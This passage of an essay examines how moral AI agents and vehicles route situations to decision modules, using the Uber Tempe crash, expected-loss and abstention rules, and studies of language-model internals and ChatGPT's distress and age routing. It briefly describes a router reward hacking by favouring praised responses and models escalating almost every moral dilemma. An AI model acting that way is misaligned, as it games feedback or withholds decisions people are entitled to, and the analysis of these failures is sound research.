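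The crash is a well-documented case in which a machine's behaviour depended on how it classified what was in front of it, though it doesn't test an artificial moral agent, because the car wasn't one. The software classified each object and used the class to predict where the object would go. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It also used the object's previous positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

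| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
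| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly on its path |

The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Uber's software changed its label too often, whereas the care-home robot kept its label too long and went on comforting the widow after she had calmed down.

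The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but even the right label might not have been enough, because the software had no built-in expectation that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her speed. In Mars's terms, the software had picked the wrong category and also lacked a fully suitable one.

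The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid the woman within the software's braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake to those limits just to reduce the force of a collision. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

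A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the earlier predictions mattered, because the car still had room to stop when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained.

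The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the misclassification, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her. In the last three minutes, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times, and she was looking there for most of the final six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

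The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. The other two factors it listed were that the pedestrian, who had taken drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee such tests.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The wrong labels were so dangerous partly because neither the operator nor a second system was in a position to make up for them.

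After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber made these changes together, the simulation doesn't show which of them would have saved her.

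Uber's test fleet had already travelled that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to expect this. However, Uber's software had no proper way to represent such a situation.

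## Designs that limit the damage

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software so that relabeling an object no longer erased the car's record of where that object had been. The classifier could still make mistakes, but each one would do less harm. Designers of moral agents can similarly limit the harm from mistakes by using more of the router's output than its top label, letting the robot hand a case to a person, or restricting what any module may do. They can also try to make the router more accurate by letting it learn from outcomes, although this is difficult.

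### Choosing by expected loss

When the resident asks how many of her sleeping tablets would be dangerous, the router could return a probability for each class instead of a single label, such as 0.60 for information, 0.30 for distress and 0.10 for danger. These probabilities are invented, as are the losses in the table, which measure how bad each response would be in each kind of situation.

| Response | Information (0.60) | Distress (0.30) | Danger (0.10) | Expected loss |
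|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 4 | 50 | 6.2 |
| Comforting | 2 | 0 | 40 | 5.2 |
| Safety check | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Calling a nurse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

To get the expected loss of a response, the robot multiplies each loss by the probability of that kind of situation and adds the results. It then picks the action a with the smallest total:

Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y | x) · L(a, y),

where p(y | x) is the probability that situation x belongs to class y, and L(a, y) is the loss from action a in that class.

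The robot should therefore call a nurse. Hard routing would send the question to the honesty module, because "information" is the most probable class. That module would give the full answer, which is the worst of the four options. The router's top label is probably right here, but the full answer is still a bad choice because 5 of its 6.2 points come from the least likely class.

The idea is much older than machine ethics. Chow (1957) applied it to machines that read printed characters, weighting the consequences of each decision. Thornton (2018) applied it to driving in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, developing a speed controller for pedestrian crossings that acts on the estimated probability that someone will cross, and tested the controller in a car on a closed course.

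The losses can be rough estimates, because calling a nurse remains the best choice as long as answering or comforting a resident in danger has a loss of more than 8. The choice is more sensitive to the probability of danger. If information stays twice as likely as distress, the robot should comfort the resident when the probability of danger is below about 1.7%, call a nurse when it is between 1.7% and 33%, and do the safety check itself when it is higher.

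This method catches errors in which the router ranked the right class second or third. It doesn't help with the two residents who quarrel over being read to, because the table has no column for fairness, or with the untouched lunch if the router gives housekeeping nearly all the probability. The table is also built for situations that belong to exactly one class, but the widow's question about her husband is both a request for information and a sign of distress.

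Very large losses cause a different problem. If the loss for answering a resident in danger were 10,000 instead of 50, a robot choosing between answering fully and calling a nurse would call the nurse over a one-in-5,000 chance of danger, even if the question were otherwise a plain request for information. Few routers could tell a one-in-5,000 chance from a one-in-50,000 chance. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) warn that costs of very different sizes can make a car's controls change rapidly or produce extreme actions. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous penalty for disbelief outweighs every other consideration.

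### Letting several modules count

Soft weighting lets several modules influence the decision, each in proportion to how likely it is to apply. If the modules score every response on a common scale and the robot adds up the weighted scores, the calculation is the same as for expected loss, except that the losses come from the modules, so nobody has to fill in a table. But the modules may have no common scale, as with Stenseke's virtue strengths.

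Gerdes and Thornton use weights to control a car. Their simplest example scores a planned path by

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|,

where e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at step i, and δ(i) is the steering angle. The car chooses the controls with the lowest J. A large C₁ makes it follow the path closely, while a large C₂ makes it steer gently.

Thornton and her colleagues treat such weights as the vehicle's virtues. An automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians. Stenseke describes a version in which the weights follow from "role morality", the behaviour society accepts from someone in a particular role. For example, an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light.

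These virtue weights don't need a router because the designers know the vehicle's role in advance. The car can't misclassify its own role, but a taxi whose passenger has a heart attack will keep driving like an ordinary taxi unless something detects the emergency. Stenseke also objects that the model leaves out virtuous traits and learning.

Soft weighting goes badly wrong if the robot averages actions instead of scores. Gerdes and Thornton simulate a car with an obstacle in its lane, which it can avoid by passing on the left, passing on the right or braking. If one component chose left and another chose right, the average of their steering commands would send the car straight into the obstacle. Averaging two actions, a and b, is safe only if

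L(½a + ½b) ≤ ½L(a) + ½L(b),

which means that the halfway action is no worse than the average of the two. That is probably true of how far the robot should stand from a resident. It is not true of many replies. The honesty module might tell the widow gently that her husband has died and stay with her, while the compassion module might ask her to talk about him. A blend of the two, such as "He isn't coming back, but let's talk about something nicer", could leave her frightened and still not knowing why.

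The robot should therefore combine the scores and then carry out one complete response. This makes its behaviour change abruptly at certain points. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that slightly different weights could make a car choose a different way of overtaking. In the tablets case, reducing the probability of danger from 2% to 1.5% makes the robot comfort the resident instead of calling a nurse. The two responses have almost equal expected losses at that point, so the switch makes little difference to the average loss, but staff may find it hard to predict what the robot will do.

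A faulty module can also distort the result. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combined the moral judgements of four language models, then added an unreliable fifth. With plain averaging, the combined judgement agreed most closely with the unreliable model. A method that took reliability into account almost eliminated that model's influence. However, if a system measures a module's reliability by its agreement with the others, it may discount the only module that has detected the danger.

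### Moral theories that vote

Philosophers have developed similar methods for uncertainty about which moral theory is right. This differs from the router's uncertainty about what kind of situation it faces, because it can remain even when all the facts are known. In William MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty, the agent assigns each theory a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct. If the theories' scores are comparable, the agent multiplies each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. This is called maximising expected choiceworthiness.

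Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the method fails when theories don't share a common scale. If one theory measures value in units a million times smaller than another's, its scores will be a million times larger and will dominate the decision. For theories that may have no common scale, they propose that each theory's influence should depend only on the credence given to it, and they test two voting methods.

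In Nash voting, the agent gives each theory the same budget of votes for or against actions and weights those votes by its credence in the theory. In variance voting, the agent rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance, then adds them, again weighted by credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared these methods on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless the agent intervenes. With a single decision, each theory in Nash voting spent its whole budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many lives were at stake. Under variance voting, the outcome did depend on the number of lives, and the method could also find compromises, as the following example shows. The scores are Ecoffet and Lehman's for ten people on the track, and the last column is a calculation for a single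 decision with equal credence in both theories.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Combined score, variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Redirect the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Redirecting the trolley wins although neither theory ranks it first. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it in this test.

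Variance voting has its own flaw. Adding an option that ranks last under every theory can change the result. Suppose redirecting the trolley would hit one person, doing nothing would hit ten, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism. The agent redirects the trolley. Adding a "doomsday" action, by far the worst option under both theories, makes the agent do nothing instead, so the trolley hits the ten. The new option spreads out the utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one victim and ten hardly counts. This would be awkward in a modular agent, whose engineers want to add or replace parts without affecting unrelated decisions.

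Neither voting method is a good substitute for expected loss in the care home. If the three modules voted on the tablets question with the router's probabilities as credences, the honesty module would get 60% of the votes under Nash voting, and the resident would get a full answer. Variance voting, calculated from this case alone, would also choose the full answer. Rescaling is meant to stop a theory from winning just because it uses large numbers, but here the numbers are large because someone might die.

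Voting might still help when the facts are clear and the moral disagreement is real, as in the question of whether to tell the widow, but it can't correct a misreading of the situation. Ecoffet and Lehman note that agents in the real world would need classifiers to recognise morally relevant events, such as injuries and emotional reactions.

### Handing the case to a person

Calling a nurse is a form of abstention, in which the robot declines to decide and passes the case on. The standard rule for when a classifier should abstain also goes back to Chow. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the most likely label has probability p<sub>max</sub>, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p<sub>max</sub>. The classifier should therefore abstain when

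p<sub>max</sub> ≤ 1 − c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes Chow's rule, under which a classifier abstains when its confidence in the most likely label is below a threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.3 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.7, so a robot that is 60% sure how to classify a situation should abstain.

The simple rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the router gave information a probability of 0.95 and danger 0.05, the top probability would be well above the threshold, and the robot would answer the question about the tablets. But under the losses in the table, the full answer would have an expected loss of 2.5, and calling a nurse only 2. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a more general rule that covers this case by abstaining whenever the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining.

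Both versions need calibrated probabilities. For example, about one in ten of the situations to which the router gives a 10% chance of danger should be dangerous. Suppose the true probabilities in the tablets case are still 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but the router outputs 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The robot then calculates an expected loss of 1.72 for comforting her, which is less than the loss for calling a nurse, so it comforts her, even though the true expected loss is 5.2.

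*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an earlier paper on image classification, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class works better. A care home could require more confidence to classify a situation as "housekeeping" than as "danger".

Asking a language model how confident it is may not help. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether its answer to a factual question was correct and whether it would abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one measure of Gemma 4's stated confidence scored 0.94 for abstention but 0.52 for correctness.

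*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: ambiguity, when a case could belong to several known classes, and novelty, when it is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, but the quarrel over who gets read to is a case of novelty, so the robot would need a separate way to detect it.

Abstaining also requires someone to take over. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies systems limited by how fast people can handle the cases passed to them, so the designer caps the share of cases passed on instead of assigning a loss to each one. In the care home, the loss from calling a nurse would rise as she got busier. Once it exceeded 2.7, the robot should do the safety check itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and argues that beyond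 a certain point, passing on more cases makes a system less safe because it uses up the attention needed for dangerous cases.

Whether an agent should defer to a person also depends on that person's ability. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that takes this into account won't always defer where it is most uncertain, since the person may be no better at those cases. It should also ask early, before its actions have irreversible effects. Gerdes and Thornton asked whether a self-driving car that predicts a crash should return control to a driver who may have been doing something else, and the operator in Tempe did react too late.

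A person who takes over in name only may end up with the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A nurse could be in this position if her alert reads only "resident needs attention" and nobody has told her about the tablets.

The robot could instead ask the resident a question and keep control of the case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that the best question isn't always about whatever is most uncertain. The router assigns a probability of 30% to distress and 10% to danger, so distress is more uncertain. But finding out whether the resident was in danger would reduce the expected loss by 0.8, compared with 0.6 for distress. These figures assume that she answers truthfully, which someone planning suicide might not do.

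### Do models abstain from moral decisions?

Recent experiments with language models have had conflicting results. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) presented people and models with pairs of patients and asked them to choose who should receive a kidney or to flip a coin. The models chose the coin flip in very few cases, much less often than people did.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested six models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of crash scenarios for self-driving cars, and gave them the option to escalate the decision. The models escalated in 68% to 100% of cases. The paper treats this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer.

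The two results may differ because flipping a coin still decides who gets the kidney, while escalating leaves the decision to someone else. The models and instructions also differed. Abstaining in almost every case is not much better than never abstaining, since it doesn't separate the hard cases from the easy ones. When the researchers withheld a hint, the accuracy of Mixtral's predictions fell from 65.1% to 39.5%. Its escalation rate also fell slightly, from 96.5% to 93.5%, although lower accuracy would be a reason to escalate more often.

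Wording can have a much larger effect. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) asked models moral questions about individuals, either giving a demographic cue directly or hiding it in a puzzle. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma 2 abstained 99.2% of the time when the cue was direct, but 3.4% when it was in an easy puzzle. Most of the other models hardly ever abstained in either version.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 and GPT models were overconfident in their moral choices compared with people, even where the models' preferences differed from the human consensus. A router with the same fault would abstain too rarely in cases where people would hesitate.

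These experiments tested general-purpose models on short dilemmas, and none measured whether abstaining led to a better decision. A care home would need to know that before relying on abstention.

### Limits that every module must obey

Designers can also forbid certain actions no matter which module handles the case. For example, they could prohibit every module from telling a resident what dose of a drug would be dangerous. The honesty module would still receive the question about the tablets, but it couldn't state the dangerous dose. An ethical governor could enforce such a limit.

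Gerdes and Thornton explain why a constraint can work better than a very large penalty. A car should avoid hitting a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer, so it makes little sense to decide whether a collision is a thousand or a million times worse than a sharp turn. They treat avoiding collisions as a constraint, which rules out any path that leads to a collision as long as another path exists. They rank these constraints, so the car must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then any other object.

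The last of these rules is useful when classification fails, because the car doesn't have to know what an object is to avoid it. For the same reason, limits in a care home are more reliable if they depend on few labels. A rule against giving dangerous doses to residents at risk of suicide works only if something has recognised the risk. Extending the rule to every resident removes that requirement, but it also blocks a resident who wants to avoid taking too many doses by accident.

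Strict limits can leave a machine with nothing useful to do. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, a car that may never cross the lane markings stops behind an obstacle and stays there, adding to the blockage for traffic behind it. Gerdes and Thornton suggest "soft constraints", which hold whenever the car can satisfy all of them. When it can't, breaking a constraint carries a very large penalty instead, so the car can break the least important one. This brings back the need to compare harms, but only when the rules conflict.

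Shared limits catch harmful actions that the designers foresaw, even when the router is confident. They are much worse at catching omissions. A general ban on harm would not have made the robot notice that a resident had stopped eating. The designers could require it to tell a nurse before clearing away a third untouched meal, but they would have to think of that case in advance.

### Learning from bad outcomes

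Stenseke suggests that exceptionally negative feedback might mean the router chose the wrong virtue network, and that exceptionally positive feedback could reinforce its choice. This is the only one of the five remedies that could make the router more accurate. It works only if a bad label can be distinguished from other causes of failure by looking at the outcomes.

Bad luck can produce the same signal. In BridgeWorld, if stream levels are evenly spread, even an agent with the ideal courage of 0 drowns along with the victim in a quarter of its rescue attempts. In these cases the call for help correctly went to the courage network, and the network's choice was sensible. An observer that followed Stenseke's suggestion might still conclude that calls for help should go to a different virtue.

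A poor module can do the same. If the honesty module bluntly tells the widow that her husband is dead, and she becomes hysterical, the fault may lie in the wording. Sending her question to the compassion module next time would not make the honesty module any less blunt.

A bad outcome can be weak evidence of misrouting, as an invented example shows. Suppose a router misroutes 100 of 1,000 cases. Disaster follows in 20% of the misrouted cases and, because of bad luck or poor modules, in 4% of the others. That makes 20 disasters after misrouting and 36 after correct routing. If the router treated every disaster as a routing mistake, it would be wrong nearly two thirds of the time, and it would still miss 80 of its 100 actual mistakes.

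Positive feedback could be worse. If the resident thanked the robot for telling her the number of tablets, her thanks would now reinforce the router's choice as well as the honesty module's answer. More generally, a router that learns from praise may send cases to whichever module is praised most, which will be the compassion module if residents prefer comfort to bad news. This would be reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to maximise its reward. Stenseke warns of it, though in discussing agents that can change their own goals.

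Feedback also doesn't show which label would have been right. To find out, someone could give the recorded situation to the other modules and compare their responses. If another module would have done clearly better, the router probably made a mistake. If every module would have done badly, the robot may lack a suitable one. If the chosen response was the best available given what the robot knew, the outcome was probably bad luck. This review requires detailed records and a person, or at least a system other than the router, to judge the alternatives.

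Some harms are too serious to let happen even once so that an agent can learn from them. A robot must not learn to recognise suicidal residents from their deaths. Deaths are also too rare in any one home to train a classifier, and the harm from a missed meal may appear only weeks later. Stenseke proposes that agents could also learn by simulating possible situations internally, which would hurt nobody. But the simulation has to include the right consequences, and designers who never thought of an untouched lunch as a warning sign are unlikely to simulate it. Staff could add cases in which they noticed a problem just in time, such as when a nurse found a full tray before the robot cleared it away.

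## Routing in current language models

Stenseke's router is still a proposal, but the language models behind today's chatbots routinely use routers. Some work inside a model and choose which of its parts will process each piece of text. Others work outside it and choose which model, or which set of rules, will handle a user's message. Routers outside the model use labels that people would recognise, such as "in distress" or "under 18". A router inside a model learns its own way of dividing up text, so researchers have to test whether the division is related to morality.

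### Looking for a moral expert

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token goes through all of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with a set of smaller networks, called "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A very large model can then run with relatively little computation, because it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

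Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, looked for moral specialists among the experts of OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers and 64 experts in each. OLMoE's router scores all 64 experts, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and keeps the eight highest. If h is the model's internal representation of a token, E<sub>i</sub>(h) is the output of expert i, and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight, the experts together contribute

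y = Σ<sub>i in top 8</sub> w<sub>i</sub> · E<sub>i</sub>(h),

where the eight weights add up to one. This mixes hard routing with soft weighting, since 56 experts are left out and the other eight count in proportion to their probabilities. The router chooses again at every layer, so by the end a single token has been through 128 experts.

Nobody assigns the experts their specialities. Earlier research found that experts in another model partly specialise by type of token, so training might conceivably produce a moral expert too. But OLMoE's training included a penalty when the router used some experts much more than others.

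Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs of similar sentences, one moral and one neutral. In one pair, the moral sentence describes a manager promoting the most qualified candidate despite personal ties, and the neutral one describes a manager promoting whoever applied first, though this is arguably about fairness too. For each expert, he trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones using only that expert's output. If only a few experts specialised in morality, their probes should do well and the others should be close to 50%. Instead, 1,020 of the 1,024 probes were right more than 75% of the time. At layer 14, even the worst of the 64 probes was right 84% of the time.

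These probes are weaker evidence than they look. Every expert in a layer receives the same input, which already contains the moral information, so an expert could pass that information on without processing it.

The router's behaviour is more informative. Reblitz-Richardson compared the average probability that the router gave each expert on moral and on neutral sentences. The largest gap for any expert was 1.8 percentage points, which he calls negligible. But that gap is large relative to an average expert's share, which is only 1/64, or about 1.6%. The expert with the largest gap might have received 0.8% on neutral text and 2.6% on moral text, which is more than three times as much. Even so, it would get only a small part of the moral text, and it is the most extreme case out of 1,024. OLMoE's router therefore treats moral and neutral text somewhat differently, but it doesn't concentrate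 moral text in one expert.

The analysis averaged the tokens in each sentence before applying the router, which normally works token by token, so it could have missed a preference for particular words. It also compared moral text with neutral text, so it does not show whether text about honesty and text about compassion go to different experts. It covered only OLMoE, a small model that had not yet been trained to chat.

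In another test relevant to misrouting, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the router's scores, which changes the choice of experts, and checked whether a probe could still pick out moral sentences from the experts' combined output. His published averages imply that with noise six times the normal scale of the scores, the probe's accuracy stayed above 60% in 15 of the 16 layers, a modest threshold given that guessing yields 50%. Still, some moral information in OLMoE survives almost any choice of experts because nearly all of them carry it, whereas the agent's whole response changes if Stenseke's router picks the wrong network.

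Noise added to the layers' full output did much more damage. OLMoE lost the moral information at about a quarter of the noise that a dense model of similar active size could tolerate, although the best probes scored 99.0% on both. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the experts' combined output, which was on average 74 times smaller than the corresponding output in the dense model. Noise like this doesn't occur in normal use, but he predicts that further training could damage the moral information by accident.

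### Where two moral theories part

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) looked for layers in which utilitarian and duty-based (deontological) reasoning share a path and then separate. They found a moral division of labour in three dense chat models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Yi-1.5). All three are several years behind current models and have only six or seven billion weights.

Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward units, which process it further. The method has four steps:

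1. Train a probe on every attention head to find the heads that predict the correct answers to questions about duties, and those that do so for questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.
2. Pick out the feed-forward units most closely aligned with the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism" in the model's vocabulary.
3. Count a layer as a branch point if the two theories share some attention heads there but have largely different feed-forward units.
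4. At each branch point, stop the shared heads from influencing the units that belong only to the unwanted theory.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci then gave the models 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and counted how many answers named each moral theory. The table shows the share of answers that named utilitarianism.

| Model | No intervention | Utilitarian setting | Duty-based setting |
|---|---|---|---|
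| Llama 2 | 61% | 84% | 18% |
| Vicuna | 82% | 60% | 14% |
| Yi-1.5 | 59% | 91% | 14% |

The intervention worked in five of the six cases. The paper describes Vicuna's result under the utilitarian setting as "a milder response", but the figure fell from 82% to 60% when the intervention was meant to raise it.

They also built a dial that can be set anywhere between the two theories. Let s<sub>U</sub> and s<sub>D</sub> measure how strongly the model's internal state points in the utilitarian and duty-based directions. The user chooses weights α<sub>U</sub> and α<sub>D</sub> that add up to one, and the method makes the smallest change to the internal state that gives

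s<sub>D</sub> − s<sub>U</sub> = log(α<sub>D</sub> / α<sub>U</sub>).

For a utilitarian weight of 0.8, the difference has to be log(0.25), or about −1.39. On Llama 2, the average probability of naming utilitarianism stayed within five percentage points of the chosen weight at all eleven settings. On Vicuna, it differed by up to 14 points. Writing the weights into the prompt worked much worse. When the prompt gave utilitarianism a weight of 40%, Llama 2's average probability of naming it was about 10%.

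The main difficulty with these results is that the researchers selected the feed-forward units for their connection with the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", then measured success by whether the answers used those words. A model could name a different theory and still give the same verdict on the dilemma. However, the paper also reports a human evaluation that supports the method.

The branch points, if they are real, are compatible with the OLMoE results. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether moral text goes to different experts from neutral text, while Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci asked what happens within a model that is already answering a moral question. The two studies also looked at parts of very different sizes. An OLMoE expert contains about a thousand units, so each expert could have its own utilitarian and duty-based units, and a comparison between whole experts wouldn't reveal them.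 The studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have looked for branch points in OLMoE.

Neither study found a separate moral module. According to *Where Paths Split*, between 15% and 26% of the units in an average layer are specific to utilitarianism. An engineer can weaken their influence but can't take them out and test them separately, which would be possible with Stenseke's courage network.

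### Moving a sensitive message to another model

Routing between models is easier to study because engineers choose the labels. By September 2025, ChatGPT had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which spend longer on a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that if the system detected signs of acute distress, it would soon send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

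The trigger became broader later that month, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). This category includes conversations that are not emergencies, such as a widow's fond memories of her husband, as well as acute distress. Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. He said that the router switches models temporarily and for individual messages, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the switch is therefore obvious only to users who ask.

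OpenAI later began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, GPT-5 Instant, which is designed for quick replies, according to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*. The original argument for the transfer was that a model that thinks for longer would handle these moments better, while the argument for GPT-5 Instant was speed. Both could be right, since someone in distress may need a careful answer but may not wait long for it.

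Choosing a model for every message avoids relying on an outdated label, as the care-home robot did when it kept comforting the widow, but it can make the tone change abruptly. A user who writes three messages about her divorce and one about her tax return could get answers from two models, and she would have to ask why they sounded different.

The announcements don't give error rates for missed distress or for needless transfers of ordinary conversations. The closest evidence comes from a related feature, which alerts parents when the system detects acute distress in their child. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by an institute at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. A tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself on a new account linked to a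 parent, and no alert arrived. Other conversations on new accounts lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert. The testers received four alerts in all, only on accounts that already had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

OpenAI said afterwards that its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This delay may explain some of the missed alerts, but Fowler reports failures well beyond the first several hours. The tests don't show that the model router missed the same messages. Alerting a parent is more serious than switching models, so OpenAI may well require stronger evidence for an alert.

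### Guessing a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals that the prediction model uses, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds the general topics of conversation. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer rules, which is a form of abstention.

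This routing leads to a set of rules instead of another model. Since August 2026, these rules have been part of a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Constantin (2026) reported at the launch, in *ChatGPT for Teens*, that this version also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings.

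OpenAI tells users more about this decision than about a change of model. When a new prediction moves an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI emails the user and shows a prompt in the app. The user can then prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

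The Decoder summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. The same article said about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million people misclassified. The error mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely.

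The system also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and objected to handing over more personal details to get out. It's unclear how many there are, and without that number the 12% is of little use for judging the system. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system wrongly flags 5% of adults, both invented figures. It would then flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults. OpenAI could reduce the 12% by flagging more accounts, but this would put more adults in the teen version.

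Common Sense Media's testers tried to trigger the switch to the teen version. Over a week, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched. The testers then repeatedly said they were 13. ChatGPT remarked on what people are like at that age, but the accounts stayed classified as adult.

The chat model had evidently processed the relevant fact, but the system that assigns the rules had not acted on it. Jahn and colleagues' GRACE could fail in the same way if its Decision-Making Module detected a danger that its Moral Module had failed to detect. But a week of testing on a limited number of accounts can't establish an error rate. Some of OpenAI's signals, such as usage patterns, build up over time, and its predictions can change, so it might have reclassified the testers' accounts later. A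 13-year-old would have been using the adult version in the meantime.

A correct label didn't guarantee a better answer either. The researchers had spent weeks testing accounts registered to teenagers when ChatGPT for Teens appeared, so they repeated many of the tests. The new version refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinical reviewers thought should get a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Fowler doesn't say how many prompts these percentages are based on, and the model may have changed between the two rounds. Even so, the figures are a reason not to judge a routed system only by how well it assigns people.

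Some of the protections require a linked parent account as well as a correct label. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account still get the teen version, but their parents get no notifications. A system could classify such a teenager correctly and detect a crisis, but still be unable to notify the parents.

### Judging the answer instead of the intent

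Both of these systems start by classifying the user or the conversation. OpenAI introduced a training method that relies less on this step when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to judge whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse outright.

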